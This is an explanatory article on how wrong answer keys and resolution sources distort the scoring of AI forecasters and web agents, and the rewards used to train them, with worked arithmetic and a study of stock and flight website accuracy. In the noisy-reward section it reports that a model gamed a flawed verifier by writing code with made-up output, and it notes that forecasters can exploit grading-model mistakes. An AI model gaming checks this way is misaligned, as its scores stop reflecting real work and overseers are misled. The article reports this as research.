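# Grading AI forecasters and agents automatically when the trusted source is wrong

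## How a trusted source becomes the answer key

Forecasting benchmarks measure how well people and AI systems predict the future by asking them large sets of questions about coming events and comparing the predictions with what happened. Prediction markets do this by letting people bet on the outcomes. Agent benchmarks give an AI agent (a program that can browse websites and act on them) a task, such as finding a figure in a database, and check the answer it returns. With thousands of questions to mark, the usual way to establish the correct answers is to look each one up in a single trusted source, such as a statistics office, a weather station or a file of answers that the test's builders prepared earlier. If the source is wrong, or someone misreads it, the error carries over into the grade.

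### From a question to a score

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,499 forecasting questions that AI agents wrote in the autumn of 2025. One was whether the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, would report at least 2,000 US measles cases for 2025 by 31 December.

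A question's wording sets the rule for grading it by specifying a quantity, a threshold, a deadline and the resolution source, which decides the answer. Loose wording can leave a question without a clear answer. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. As the date approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, and an arbiter had to settle the matter.

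Naming the CDC avoids most of that. The agency counts only confirmed cases that health departments have reported to it, and leaves out the probable cases it knows about. So the question is about a published count, which may differ from the number of people who caught measles. On 23 December 2025, the CDC's page showed 2,012 confirmed cases, marked as preliminary (CDC, 2025).

A person, program or AI agent, called the resolver, then reads the page and records the answer. Forecasters call this step resolution. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and added another running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 when the three disagreed. They prompted the agents to interpret the criteria with extreme literalness and to write a justification that would convince someone who had just lost a lot of money on the question. The recorded answer is the label, and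 a set of labels is an answer key. A count of 2,012 should be labeled "yes", which enters the scoring formula as 1, while "no" enters as 0.

The most common formula is the Brier score. For a forecast *p* and a label *y*, it is

(*p* − *y*)²

and lower is better. A forecaster who gave the measles question 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Had the label been "no", the same forecast would have scored (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Answering 50 percent to everything earns 0.25 every time. Benchmarks report the average over all questions: in the tests by Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.134 and the older, smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. Gaps of that size are small beside the penalty for one confident miss, so wrong labels can blur them.

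The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. A rule with this property is called proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, considers a simpler rule under which the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 80 percent likely. Under the simpler rule, stating *p* earns 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at *p* = 1, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, stating 80 percent scores 0.16 on average and claiming certainty scores 0.20. But *y* is the label, and the formula has no separate term for the event, so the Brier score rewards an honest probability that the resolver will record "yes".

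### The same chain for an agent task

*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent built for the WebRetriever Challenge, a contest on live websites. Each task consists of a plain-language instruction and a starting URL. In one task, the agent had to find the consumer price index for June 2022 on PxStat, the data portal of Ireland's statistics office. It had to use the site's own menus, without search engines or third-party data, and return one answer. A grader can check such an answer exactly against a stored reference answer, and there is no partial credit.

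The links are the same as for the measles question, with the instruction as the rule, the designated site as the source, and the reference answer as the label. But a forecasting question gets its label after the forecast, while a stored reference answer is usually written before the agent visits the site, which can change in between. If the statistics office moved its index to a new base year, the figure for June 2022 would change even though no price had, and an agent that copied the new figure correctly would be marked wrong. Han found that some of the challenge's 100 public reference answers no longer matched the live sites. *TimeWarp* (2026), another test of web agents, cites this kind of drift as one reason for not using the live web.

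*EverydayBench* (2026) uses an automated judge to check each claim against the live version of the page the agent cites, instead of a stored answer key that could go stale. But the page may no longer support a correct answer if a price or review count changes before judging, and a claim that matches a mistaken page can still pass.

### Contracts that pay on the label

Prediction markets score traders' forecasts in money. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) explains that the usual contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who buys at 70 cents therefore gains 30 cents or loses 70. Traders who think the event is more than 70 percent likely have a reason to buy, and those who think it is less likely have a reason to sell, so people read the price as a probability.

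The terms can be very exact. Kalshi's *YOYCPI*, a contract on annual US inflation from a regulated American exchange, is decided by a single decimal number in the monthly release from its named source, the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Trading stops at 8:29 on the morning of the scheduled release, and revisions after the contract expires do not count. If no figure is available at expiration, the terms call for dividing the last available index value by the value twelve months earlier, raising the result to the power 13/12 and subtracting 1. This extends the last known twelve months of price growth to thirteen. If prices had risen 3 percent over those twelve months, the contract would settle on an estimate of about 3.25 percent instead of a measured rate.

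Other contract terms handle a missing figure differently. Kalshi's *ECONSTAT*, a template for contracts on economic statistics, ranks the responsible statistical agency as its first source and the data website Trading Economics as its second. If missing data leave the outcome undetermined, a rule that Kalshi filed with its regulator lets the exchange set a fair division of the payout.

On Polymarket, a larger market that runs on a blockchain, someone proposes an outcome, and it becomes final unless another person challenges it in time. No in-house office decides every outcome. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) separates three events that a single "resolved" date can hide: resolution, which selects the accepted outcome; settlement, which makes the payout enforceable; and redemption, when a holder collects. Nechepurenko also points out that the named sources, end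 dates, edge cases and later clarifications govern a market, rather than its title.

The rulings that settle prediction markets are often reused to grade AI models. KalshiBench, the benchmark Kota used to test AI resolvers, takes its correct answers from Kalshi's rulings. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) draws half of its standard questions from four forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus. A mistaken ruling can therefore pay the wrong traders and later lower the score of an AI model that had the facts right.

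### Two meanings of "authoritative"

People call a source authoritative either because it is good evidence of what happened or because the rules make its figure the answer, whatever happened. Metaculus draws this distinction in its guidance. Some questions deliberately track an organisation's actions or statements, such as the number of electoral votes according to the Electoral College. Others are about the truth and accept a source as a good enough approximation, such as the number of COVID-19 deaths according to the CDC. Metaculus adds that it is often unclear which the question's author intended.

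An invented question with real figures shows how a label can match its source and still be wrong. Suppose a benchmark had asked whether the United States would have more than 2,100 confirmed measles cases in 2025, according to the CDC's count at the end of December. That count was 2,065 as of 30 December, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *US Sees Highest Measles Case Count in Decades as Outbreaks Grow* (2026), so the label would be "no". By August 2026 the CDC (2026) had raised its figure for 2025 to 2,289. A little of the difference arises because the agency sorts cases by the week in which the rash appeared, and its 2025 ran to 3 January 2026. But the count had grown by only 53 in the week to 30 December, so three extra days are unlikely to explain 224 more cases. A forecaster who had put the probability at 90 percent would take a penalty of 0.81, even though the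 year's cases did exceed 2,100. The label is correct only for that vintage of the data, meaning the series as it stood on 30 December.

The main argument for letting the source decide even when it is wrong is that everyone knows in advance which page will settle the question, and anyone can check it. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and warns that if two careful readers understand the question differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. Changing the source later can also change the question. Bosse and colleagues warn their forecasting agents that Trading Economics and the International Monetary Fund give different figures for Ukrainian debt (1.84 billion hryvnia against 7 billion) because they define it differently.

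Markets with clear sources also tend to have fewer disputes. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, examined 529,408 Polymarket markets with data on disputes. Traders disputed 0.08 percent of those that settled on an automated price feed and 1.01 percent of those with no identifiable source. These are associations, and they measure disagreement, not error. If the rules make a page decisive, traders have little ground to challenge a label that matches it, even when the page is wrong.

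The argument for grading forecasts against the truth is that people want forecasts to act on them. A hospital planning for measles needs to know about the epidemic and has little use for a forecast of what a web page will show on December 31. Grading against the source also changes what a good forecaster should say. If an event is 30 percent likely, and the source reports it 90 percent of the time when it happens and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't, the best forecast of the source's report is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, which differs from 0.3 because it accounts for the source's mistakes.

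Resolving a question quickly can also make the answer less accurate. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* notes that early results in NASCAR races have changed after post-race reviews, which is a reason to wait for the official classification. Yet the voters who decide contested markets sometimes resolve them early when the price is already near 99.8 percent. Metaculus allows a compromise in which an election question can resolve on the first call and re-resolve if the final result disagrees. Karger and colleagues go further in ForecastBench, where they resolve questions about datasets again as the datasets are updated and revised, which is the opposite of how Kalshi treats inflation.

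The frozen rule is easiest to defend in markets, which have to pay somebody and cannot easily take the money back. A benchmark, however, can recompute its leaderboard overnight. Changing labels makes scores from different dates harder to compare, but that seems acceptable if the purpose is to find out who understands the world better.

### How the chain fails, and what a second source can reveal

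The weather reading in the table below is an invented example. The shutdown and the sanctions list come from the questions that Bosse and colleagues studied.

| Failure | Example | Could a second source reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source error: the source is false about the world | A weather service publishes 31°C for a day that peaked at 29°C | Yes, if it rests on a separate measurement |
| Missing source | A US government shutdown halts the data collection that a question depends on | The gap is visible without one, though a second source may fill it |
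| Later revision | The CDC's measles count for 2025 rises from 2,065 to 2,289 | Sometimes; a later vintage of the same source is the surer check |
| Tampering | Someone alters a war map or an airport thermometer while bets depend on it | Yes, if the tampering did not reach it too |
| Reader error: the source is right and the resolver gets it wrong | AI resolvers find no news of additions to a sanctions list and wrongly conclude that there were none | Often, though going back to the first source is surer |
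| Rule error: the wording does not settle the answer | Two bettors need an arbiter for "regularly sells" | No |

How much a second source can verify depends on where it got its information. The ABC News article *US measles cases surpass 2,000, highest in 30 years* (Kekatos, 2025) also gives the figure of 2,012, but it took that number from the CDC. Comparing the two could reveal that a resolver had misread the CDC's page, but not that the CDC's count was wrong. State health departments would be a better check on the count, and the CDC refers readers to them for the most up-to-date information.

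An independent check would miss some tampering. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, points to evidence consistent with traders pushing the price of Bitcoin during the seconds that settle a short contract. People really did trade at the manipulated price, and if the manipulation also moves prices on other exchanges, a second price feed will confirm it. Longer contracts may be a better remedy. Mahrous and Di Pietro cite research that found such manipulation in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts but none in the fifteen-minute version.

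When no honest label is available, the only option left is to annul the question so that it counts for no one's score. Metaculus calls such a question "Ambiguous" when it is unclear what happened and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question is not. More sources may settle what happened, but they can't fix an unclear question, which needs better drafting. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask question writers to decide beforehand what happens if a source stops publishing.

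Someone who finds an error may not be allowed to correct it. Metaculus will try to replace a source it judges inadequate unless the question's text forbids this. Under the inflation contract, a resolver who could prove that the bureau's published figure was wrong would still have to record that figure, unless the bureau corrected it before expiration or the exchange opened a review.

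## What wrong labels do to scores and to training

Some wrong labels therefore stay in the answer key. We can calculate their average effect on a score without knowing which ones they are. In the simplest case, every label has the same probability *e* of being wrong, regardless of the question's topic or outcome.

### Random errors and the Brier score

Let *y* now stand for what happened, instead of for the label, and let *d* = |*p* − *y*| be the forecast's distance from it. With probability 1 − *e* the label is right and the forecaster scores *d*². With probability *e* it is wrong, the distance becomes 1 − *d*, and the score is (1 − *d*)². The average is

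(1 − *e*)*d*² + *e*(1 − *d*)² = *d*² − 2*ed* + *e*

The final *e* is the same for every forecaster, so it cannot affect a ranking. But the middle term reduces the penalty more for forecasters who are further from the truth. The observed gap between two forecasters is therefore their true gap minus 2*e* times the gap in their average absolute error (the average of *d*).

That can be enough to rank the worse forecaster first. Suppose *e* = 0.05, about the error rate that Bosse and colleagues measured for their AI resolvers, and the answers to the questions are practically certain in advance. One forecaster is always off by 0.01 and the other by 0.05. The table also gives the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the recorded answer. Lower is better in every column.

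| Forecaster | Brier, all labels right | Brier, 5% wrong | Logarithmic, all labels right | Logarithmic, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off by 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0491 | 0.010 | 0.240 |
| Off by 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.051 | 0.199 |

The worse forecaster gets the better score under both rules. The better forecaster's Brier score is ahead by only 0.0024 on each question with a right label and behind by 0.0776 on each question with a wrong one, so one wrong label cancels the lead from about 32 right ones. In this example, the order reverses once more than 3 percent of labels are wrong under the Brier score, or more than 2.5 percent under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score also has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives the true outcome 100 percent gets an infinite penalty if that question's label is wrong.

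Wrong labels are less likely to change rankings on harder questions. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it calls 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the average absolute error is exactly twice the Brier score *B*, so the observed score is (1 − 4*e*)*B* + *e*. With 5 percent of labels wrong, gaps between such forecasters shrink by a fifth and the order stays the same. If the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.134 and 0.179) were true scores of calibrated forecasters, their gap of 0.045 would shrink to 0.036. Even without calibration, random errors at this rate could not reverse the two models' order on average. For that to happen, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average absolute error would have to exceed Gemini 3 Pro's by more than 0.45, but a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.179 cannot have an average absolute error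 above about 0.42.

Agent benchmarks also contain wrong verdicts, and they usually mark each task right or wrong. If random errors flip a share *e* of those marks, an agent that truly solves a share *a* of the tasks appears to solve *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*. When *e* is 5 percent, the gaps between agents shrink by a tenth, but the better agent still scores higher on average. The reversal in the table comes from the extra penalty that the Brier and logarithmic scores put on confidence.

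### The best forecast is a forecast of the label

Under any proper scoring rule, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the probability of a "yes" label, which is why 30 percent became 34 in the earlier example of an unreliable source. For an event with probability *q* and labels that are wrong at rate *e*, it is

*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e* = *q* + *e*(1 − 2*q*)

At *e* = 0.05, a forecaster who believes 90 percent should state 86 percent, and one who is certain should state 95 percent. The forecaster in the table who is always off by 0.05 has the best possible expected score.

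This shading is harmless for moderate probabilities, but it ruins forecasts of rare events. If an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the forecast that scores best on average is 5.09 percent, about fifty times too high for anyone deciding whether to insure against it.

### Errors that lean one way or cluster

Real errors are seldom spread so evenly. Suppose every event in a benchmark is a coin toss, and the resolver misses a tenth of the events that happen but never reports one that didn't. Five percent of all labels are wrong, as before, but only 45 percent are now "yes". A forecaster who always says 50 percent, the true probability, scores 0.25. One who always says 45 percent scores better, at 0.2475, and one who always says 55 percent scores 0.2575. These last two would both score 0.2525 against the true outcomes, or against labels with random errors at the same overall rate.

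Adding questions to a benchmark makes the average score depend less on which questions were chosen, but the resolver still misses a tenth of the events, so the average converges on the wrong figure. The reversal in the table also persists with more questions. A larger benchmark does reduce the chance that random flips fall disproportionately on one forecaster's most confident answers.

When wrong labels cluster in one topic, they can make all of that topic's labels useless. Suppose weather questions make up a tenth of a benchmark and have all of its wrong labels, which are still 5 percent of the total. Half of the weather labels are then wrong, so a weather label carries no information about what happened. A forecaster who knows the weather perfectly scores 0.5 on that topic, while one who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. Over the whole benchmark, this puts the expert 0.025 behind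 instead of 0.025 ahead.

Clustering also reduces a benchmark's effective size. If fifty questions depend on one weather station, a fault there can make many of their labels wrong at once. Adding more questions protects against this only if they rely on other stations.

### Scores that allow for errors

A scorer who knows how often the labels are wrong can remove the effect of the errors on average. The scorer needs *e*₁, the probability that the label is "no" when the event happened, and *e*₀, the probability that it is "yes" when the event did not happen. Liu and Chen call a score built from these rates a surrogate scoring rule in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (2018). They took the idea from machine learning, where *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon, Ravikumar and Tewari, 2013) had used unbiased losses of this kind to train classifiers.

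Write *S*(yes) and *S*(no) for a forecast's ordinary Brier score against each answer. When the label is "yes", the corrected score is

[(1 − *e*₀) *S*(yes) − *e*₁ *S*(no)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

and when the label is "no", it is

[(1 − *e*₁) *S*(no) − *e*₀ *S*(yes)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

In the earlier example, both rates are 0.05. The forecaster who is off by 0.01 now gets −0.0543 on a right label and 1.0345 on a wrong one, which averages to 0.0001, the true Brier score. The other forecaster gets −0.0475 and 0.9525, which averages to 0.0025, so the more accurate forecaster ranks first again.

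The correction makes individual scores noisier because it divides by one minus the sum of the two error rates. When both rates are 0.4, the divisor is 0.2, which multiplies everything by five. When the rates add up to 1, the divisor is zero. Liu and Chen prove that the label is then independent of the event, so the true score can't be recovered from it.

Correcting for the wrong error rates also distorts scores. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong in each direction and the scorer assumes 5 percent, the corrected score behaves as if 5.6 percent were still wrong, which is enough to reverse the ranking of the two forecasters again. If the scorer assumes 10 percent and the true rate is 5 percent, the correction overshoots and rewards exaggeration, so a forecaster who believes an event is 90 percent likely gets the best expected score by stating 95 percent.

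The obvious way to estimate the rates is to check a random sample of labels by hand against better evidence than the original source. Ten errors in 200 labels would suggest a rate of 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 9 percent, and estimating two rates separately leaves less data for each. Unless the rates are the same for all questions, the scorer also needs separate rates for each group, so in the weather example an overall rate of 5 percent would not help even though it was accurate.

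Liu and Chen also propose a method for when no checked answers exist. It treats another forecaster's report as the noisy label and estimates its error rates from how often forecasters agree. It needs many questions, many forecasters and one extra fact about the whole set of true answers. It assumes that each forecaster has the same error rates on every question and that, given the true answer, forecasters err independently. In tests on seven sets of human judgments, its rankings resembled those based on the true answers. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a version that builds the noisy label from everyone's predictions, and *Replication Markets* (2020) reports a trial of surrogate scoring on questions that would never resolve.

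Automated grading is weakest where it assumes that graders make errors independently. If three AI resolvers read the same incorrect page, they will agree, and a method that estimates error from disagreement will rate them as reliable.

### Rewarding models for resolved forecasts

Developers also use resolved questions to train forecasting models. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects about 500 questions a day from material on 72 websites. Each evening a model searches the web and makes four separate attempts at each question. The next evening, programs written for each source fetch the outcomes, and the reward for each attempt is its negative Brier score. After eight days of training, three small open models had generally become more accurate and better calibrated on a common set of 500 questions. According to Han and colleagues, Turtel and others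 had earlier used the same kind of reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model on more than 110,000 resolved Polymarket events.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the spread, and makes the above-average attempts more likely. Suppose the four forecasts are 90, 70, 50 and 20 percent and the event happens. The rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.25 and −0.64, so training favors the 90 percent forecast most. If the source wrongly reports that the event did not happen, the rewards become −0.81, −0.49, −0.25 and −0.04, and training favors the 20 percent forecast most. Because all four attempts share the same outcome label, the error reverses the ranking of the whole group.

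If a source mislabels outcomes at random with probability *e*, the forecast with the highest average reward for an event of true probability *q* is *q* + *e*(1 − 2*q*), so the model should learn to forecast slightly too close to 50%. If the source tends to miss events of some kind, the model should learn to give those events lower probabilities. This bias would then raise the model's score on a test labeled by the same source, and so look like skill.

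Missing labels may also matter. On average, 35.65 percent of FutureWorld's questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, and Han and colleagues discarded them. If some kinds of outcome take longer to appear than others, the model will train on questions that misrepresent how often each kind occurs.

### Experiments with noisy rewards

Most of the direct evidence on wrong rewards comes from mathematics and programming, where a program or a second model, called a verifier, marks each answer. A false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed GRPO mathematically and found that, when errors are random, the direction of learning depends on

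*J* = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

*J* is also the divisor in the surrogate score. If *J* is positive the model improves, if it is zero the model drifts, and if it is negative the model gets worse. As long as *J* is positive, noise slows learning without changing where it ends. At *J* = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. In experiments that trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, the direction of change reversed at zero, as predicted. Developers train for a limited number of steps, however, so slower learning can still leave the model with a lower score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, lists the scores from these experiments at *J* = 0.3. The model reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

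Two other experiments found little harm. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random 40 percent of them. The model's accuracy on a standard test rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent with clean rewards. Training failed when 50 percent of rewards were reversed, the point at which the reward carries no information. Llama-3.1-8B was much less robust, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed at 30 percent.

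Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems. They sometimes reversed every test result for a group of attempts, which is what a wrong outcome label does to a forecasting question. At every rate they tried up to 20 percent, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached without reversals. At 30 percent it was about two points lower, and from 40 percent it dropped substantially. The uncertainty is larger than the one- to two-point differences. At 20 percent, the 95 percent interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

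The explanation, when rewards are either 0 or 1, is that reversing a whole group turns every push on the model into an equal push the other way. If this happens with probability *p*, the average push is 1 − 2*p* times the clean one, so it still points in the right direction as long as *p* is below one half. Reversing individual attempts did more damage in the same experiments. At a 10 percent rate, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought scattered errors would only slow learning.

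Neither result is as reassuring about source errors as it looks. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so a problem whose reward was reversed on one pass would usually get the correct reward on the next. By contrast, a wrong figure in a database stays wrong on every pass. Lv and colleagues also found that Qwen reached 70.21 percent when they rewarded it only for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Much of the improvement evidently came from abilities the model already had, so the experiment is a weak guide to tasks where the model has to learn from the labels themselves.

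Lasting errors did more harm. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that at least 16 percent of the answers in a set of supposedly wrong mathematics answers were right. Earlier researchers had used that set to argue that label quality hardly mattered. After removing the right answers, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems with only wrong answers, and it scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on clean data. With a tenth of the labels wrong, it scored 1.5 points lower. The same model had produced the wrong answers, so training rewarded it for mistakes it already tended to make.

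They also tested errors that people had made. In a random sample of 600 tasks from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, they found and corrected 372 faulty tasks. Five models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected one. The largest had 685 billion parameters, so large models can be harmed too. Because 62 percent of the sample was faulty, the result is weak evidence about an answer key with 5 percent of its labels wrong.

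Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied verifier errors that follow a pattern a model can learn. Their models practiced adding and subtracting decimals. When the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write code with made-up output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent in the clean run. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers close to the right one. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range and put all of it on one side of the right answer. The verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse. False negatives did less harm. Even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, the models got around the rule and kept learning.

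A forecasting model cannot use a magic word in this way, because nothing it writes changes a figure from a statistics office. The one-sided test is a closer parallel to forecasting, since a source can also err mostly in one direction. Gupta and Joshi compared the 58 studies and concluded that the pattern of errors matters more than their rate. They also warn that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. No experiment described here deliberately corrupted the outcomes of forecasting questions, so the size of the effect in forecasting is unknown.

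Noise correction has had mixed success in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and others that raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected right answers because of their format. With real verifiers, the gain was between 1.2 and 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang gave the same method the true error rates for their wrong mathematics answers, and it still did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO. The method assumes that every label of a given kind is equally likely to be wrong, but the errors in Zhu and Kang's data depended on the question. Errors from a faulty source do too, so re-checking the labels is probably a better use of effort than noise correction.

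Another option is to leave outcomes out of the reward. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, call outcome rewards slow, and also noisy, mainly because poor reasoning can lead to a correct forecast by luck. They had a second model grade each stage of a forecaster's research and reasoning without knowing the outcome. This lowered the Brier score of a model with 35 billion parameters from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 ForecastBench questions. Their main comparison does not include the same model trained on outcomes, so it does not show which reward works better. Wrong outcome labels cannot affect this kind of reward, but the grading model's mistakes can, and a forecaster can learn to exploit them.

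## Stock and flight data: how often well-known sources were wrong, and what combining them achieved

The harm from wrong labels depends on how often sources are wrong and whether several sources make the same mistake. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015; first released in 2012) measured both for share prices and airline flights. The researchers chose these subjects because they expected the data to be clean, since mistakes in them have unpleasant consequences for people. The main figures date from 2011, so they are less useful for judging how accurate any of these websites is now than for seeing how sources make the same mistakes and what happens when they are combined.

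### Ninety-three websites

For the stock data, Li and colleagues searched Google and Yahoo for share quotes and kept 55 websites that their software could read. On every weekday in July 2011, an hour after the market closed, they looked up 1,000 stocks on each site and compared 16 kinds of figure, including the last price, trading volume, dividend and price-to-earnings ratio. For the flight data, they used the sites of three airlines and eight airports, plus 27 others, such as travel agencies. Every day in December 2011, they looked up 1,200 flights and compared gates, scheduled times and actual times. They treated times as equal if they were up to ten minutes apart, and numbers as equal if they differed by up to 1 percent of the median for that kind of figure.

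The study checked each site's values against reference values. For 200 of the stocks, it took a vote among five popular financial sites, using only figures that at least three of the five supplied. For 100 of the flights, it took the airlines' own pages as correct. In the table, accuracy is the share of a site's values that matched the reference, and coverage is the share of values that the site supplied at all.

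| Source | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Google Finance | 94% | 82% |
| Yahoo! Finance | 93% | 81% |
| NASDAQ | 92% | 84% |
| MSN Money | 91% | 89% |
| Bloomberg | 83% | 81% |
| Orbitz (flights) | 98% | 87% |
| Travelocity (flights) | 95% | 71% |
| Airport websites, average | 94% | 3% |

Less famous sites were often worse. Average accuracy was 86 percent for stock sites and 80 percent for flight sites, and ten of the flight sites were below 70 percent. One stock site, StockSmart, had stopped updating its data on 1 June and scored 6 percent.

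A wrong figure changes a yes-or-no label only if it falls on the other side of the question's threshold from the true figure, so an accuracy of 94 percent does not mean that 6 percent of a benchmark's labels would be wrong. Most mistakes about a share price would leave the label unchanged if the question were whether the price had doubled, but many would change it if the question were whether the price had risen that day.

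The sites also disagreed more about some figures than others. Excluding StockSmart, they gave an average of 1.33 different values for a stock's last price, but 6.89 for its price-to-earnings ratio. A question about a closing price is therefore much safer to resolve from a single website than one about a ratio the website has to calculate.

### How good were the reference values?

Li and colleagues graded the five financial sites against a standard that the sites had helped to set. Whether this matters depends on how independent the sites were. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and each site is right 90 percent of the time. If the sites err independently, the majority is right 99.1 percent of the time. Each site agrees with the majority 90.2 percent of the time, so its measured accuracy is almost exactly its true accuracy.

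Now suppose that three of the five sites repeat the same data feed. Their shared answer always has the majority, so those three sites score 100 percent. The other two are just as accurate but score only 82 percent, because they match the feed only when both are right (81 percent of the time) or both are wrong (1 percent). None of the real sites scored 100 percent, so nothing this extreme happened in 2011. But if some of them bought data such as earnings figures from the same supplier, that would have raised their scores in the same way.

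Voting also marks a source wrong for using an unusual definition. Li and colleagues think Bloomberg scored only 83 percent because it may have defined some statistics differently, including earnings per share and yield. Its figures could have been correct under its own definitions.

The flight reference has a different weakness, because an airline can be wrong about when a plane actually left. Its page is authoritative about the scheduled departure time almost by definition, since the airline sets that time. Orbitz's 98 percent is the rate at which it agreed with the airlines, so if both showed the same wrong time, the study counted Orbitz as right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that trusting certain sources sometimes put wrong or overly rounded values into their reference set.

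### Why the sites disagreed

Li and colleagues investigated 25 stock items and 25 flight items by hand. Each set included 20 random items and the five with the most conflicting values. Because those five weren't chosen at random, the shares below are only a rough guide to disagreements in general.

| Cause of disagreement | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Differing definitions | 46% | 33% |
| Symbol matched to the wrong company | 6% | none found |
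| Out-of-date data | 34% | 11% |
| Apparent plain error, including one wrong unit | 14% | 56% |

Sites defined the same terms differently. A site might report a dividend for a quarter, a half-year or a year. A 52-week low might or might not include the current day. Some flight sites counted a plane as departed when it left the gate, and others when it took off.

Even a single authoritative source can change its definitions. *Reclassified to Conform* (Martin, 2026) gives an example from Apple's annual reports. The report for fiscal 2021 listed "other" financing cash flows for 2020 as −$126 million, and the next year's report listed them as $754 million because Apple had moved $880 million of proceeds from issuing stock into that line. Both figures were right, so a question asking for "other financing cash flows in 2020" would have two defensible answers.

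Some of the plain errors were easy to spot. Three tracking and travel sites gave three different scheduled arrival times for American Airlines flight 119 on 8 December 2011, which was due at 9:40 p.m. FlightAware's time implied an implausibly quick trip across the United States. Orbitz, the most accurate of the well-known flight sites, had the wrong departure time.

These causes need different remedies. In a benchmark, differing definitions would be a rule error, which only better wording can fix. Stale data requires checking the same page again later or finding out when the site last updated it. Comparing sources works best for plain errors, which caused most of the disagreement about flights but only about a seventh of the disagreement about stocks.

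### Voting, and the arithmetic of shared origin

The simplest way to combine sources is to take the most common value. On the day that Li and colleagues examined most closely, this was right for 90.8 percent of the stock figures and 86.4 percent of the flight figures. Such a vote among dozens of sites was less accurate than several of the well-known sites were on the values they supplied.

When more than half of the stock sites gave the same value, that value was right 98 percent of the time. For flights, it was right only 88 percent of the time, mainly because sites copied from one another.

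Suppose three sources each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

So the vote is right 97.2 percent of the time. If two of the three sources are copies of each other, they always outvote the third, and the majority is right only when the copied answer is right, which is 90 percent of the time. The vote is then no more accurate than the copied source alone, and adding ten more copies would not change that. If one source copies another on half of the questions and answers the rest independently, the vote is right 93.6 percent of the time.

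When two of three sources are copies and the third is more accurate, a majority vote is less accurate than the third source alone. If the copies are right 70 percent of the time and the third source 90 percent, the vote is right only 70 percent of the time.

Shared origin also changes what a split vote means. With three independent sources, a two-to-one split favors the majority by nine to one, because one source is much more likely to be wrong than two. If the two that agree are copies, they count as one answer, and each side is equally likely to be right. Similarly, in the flight data, the leading value was right only half the time when between 50 and 60 percent of the sites supported it.

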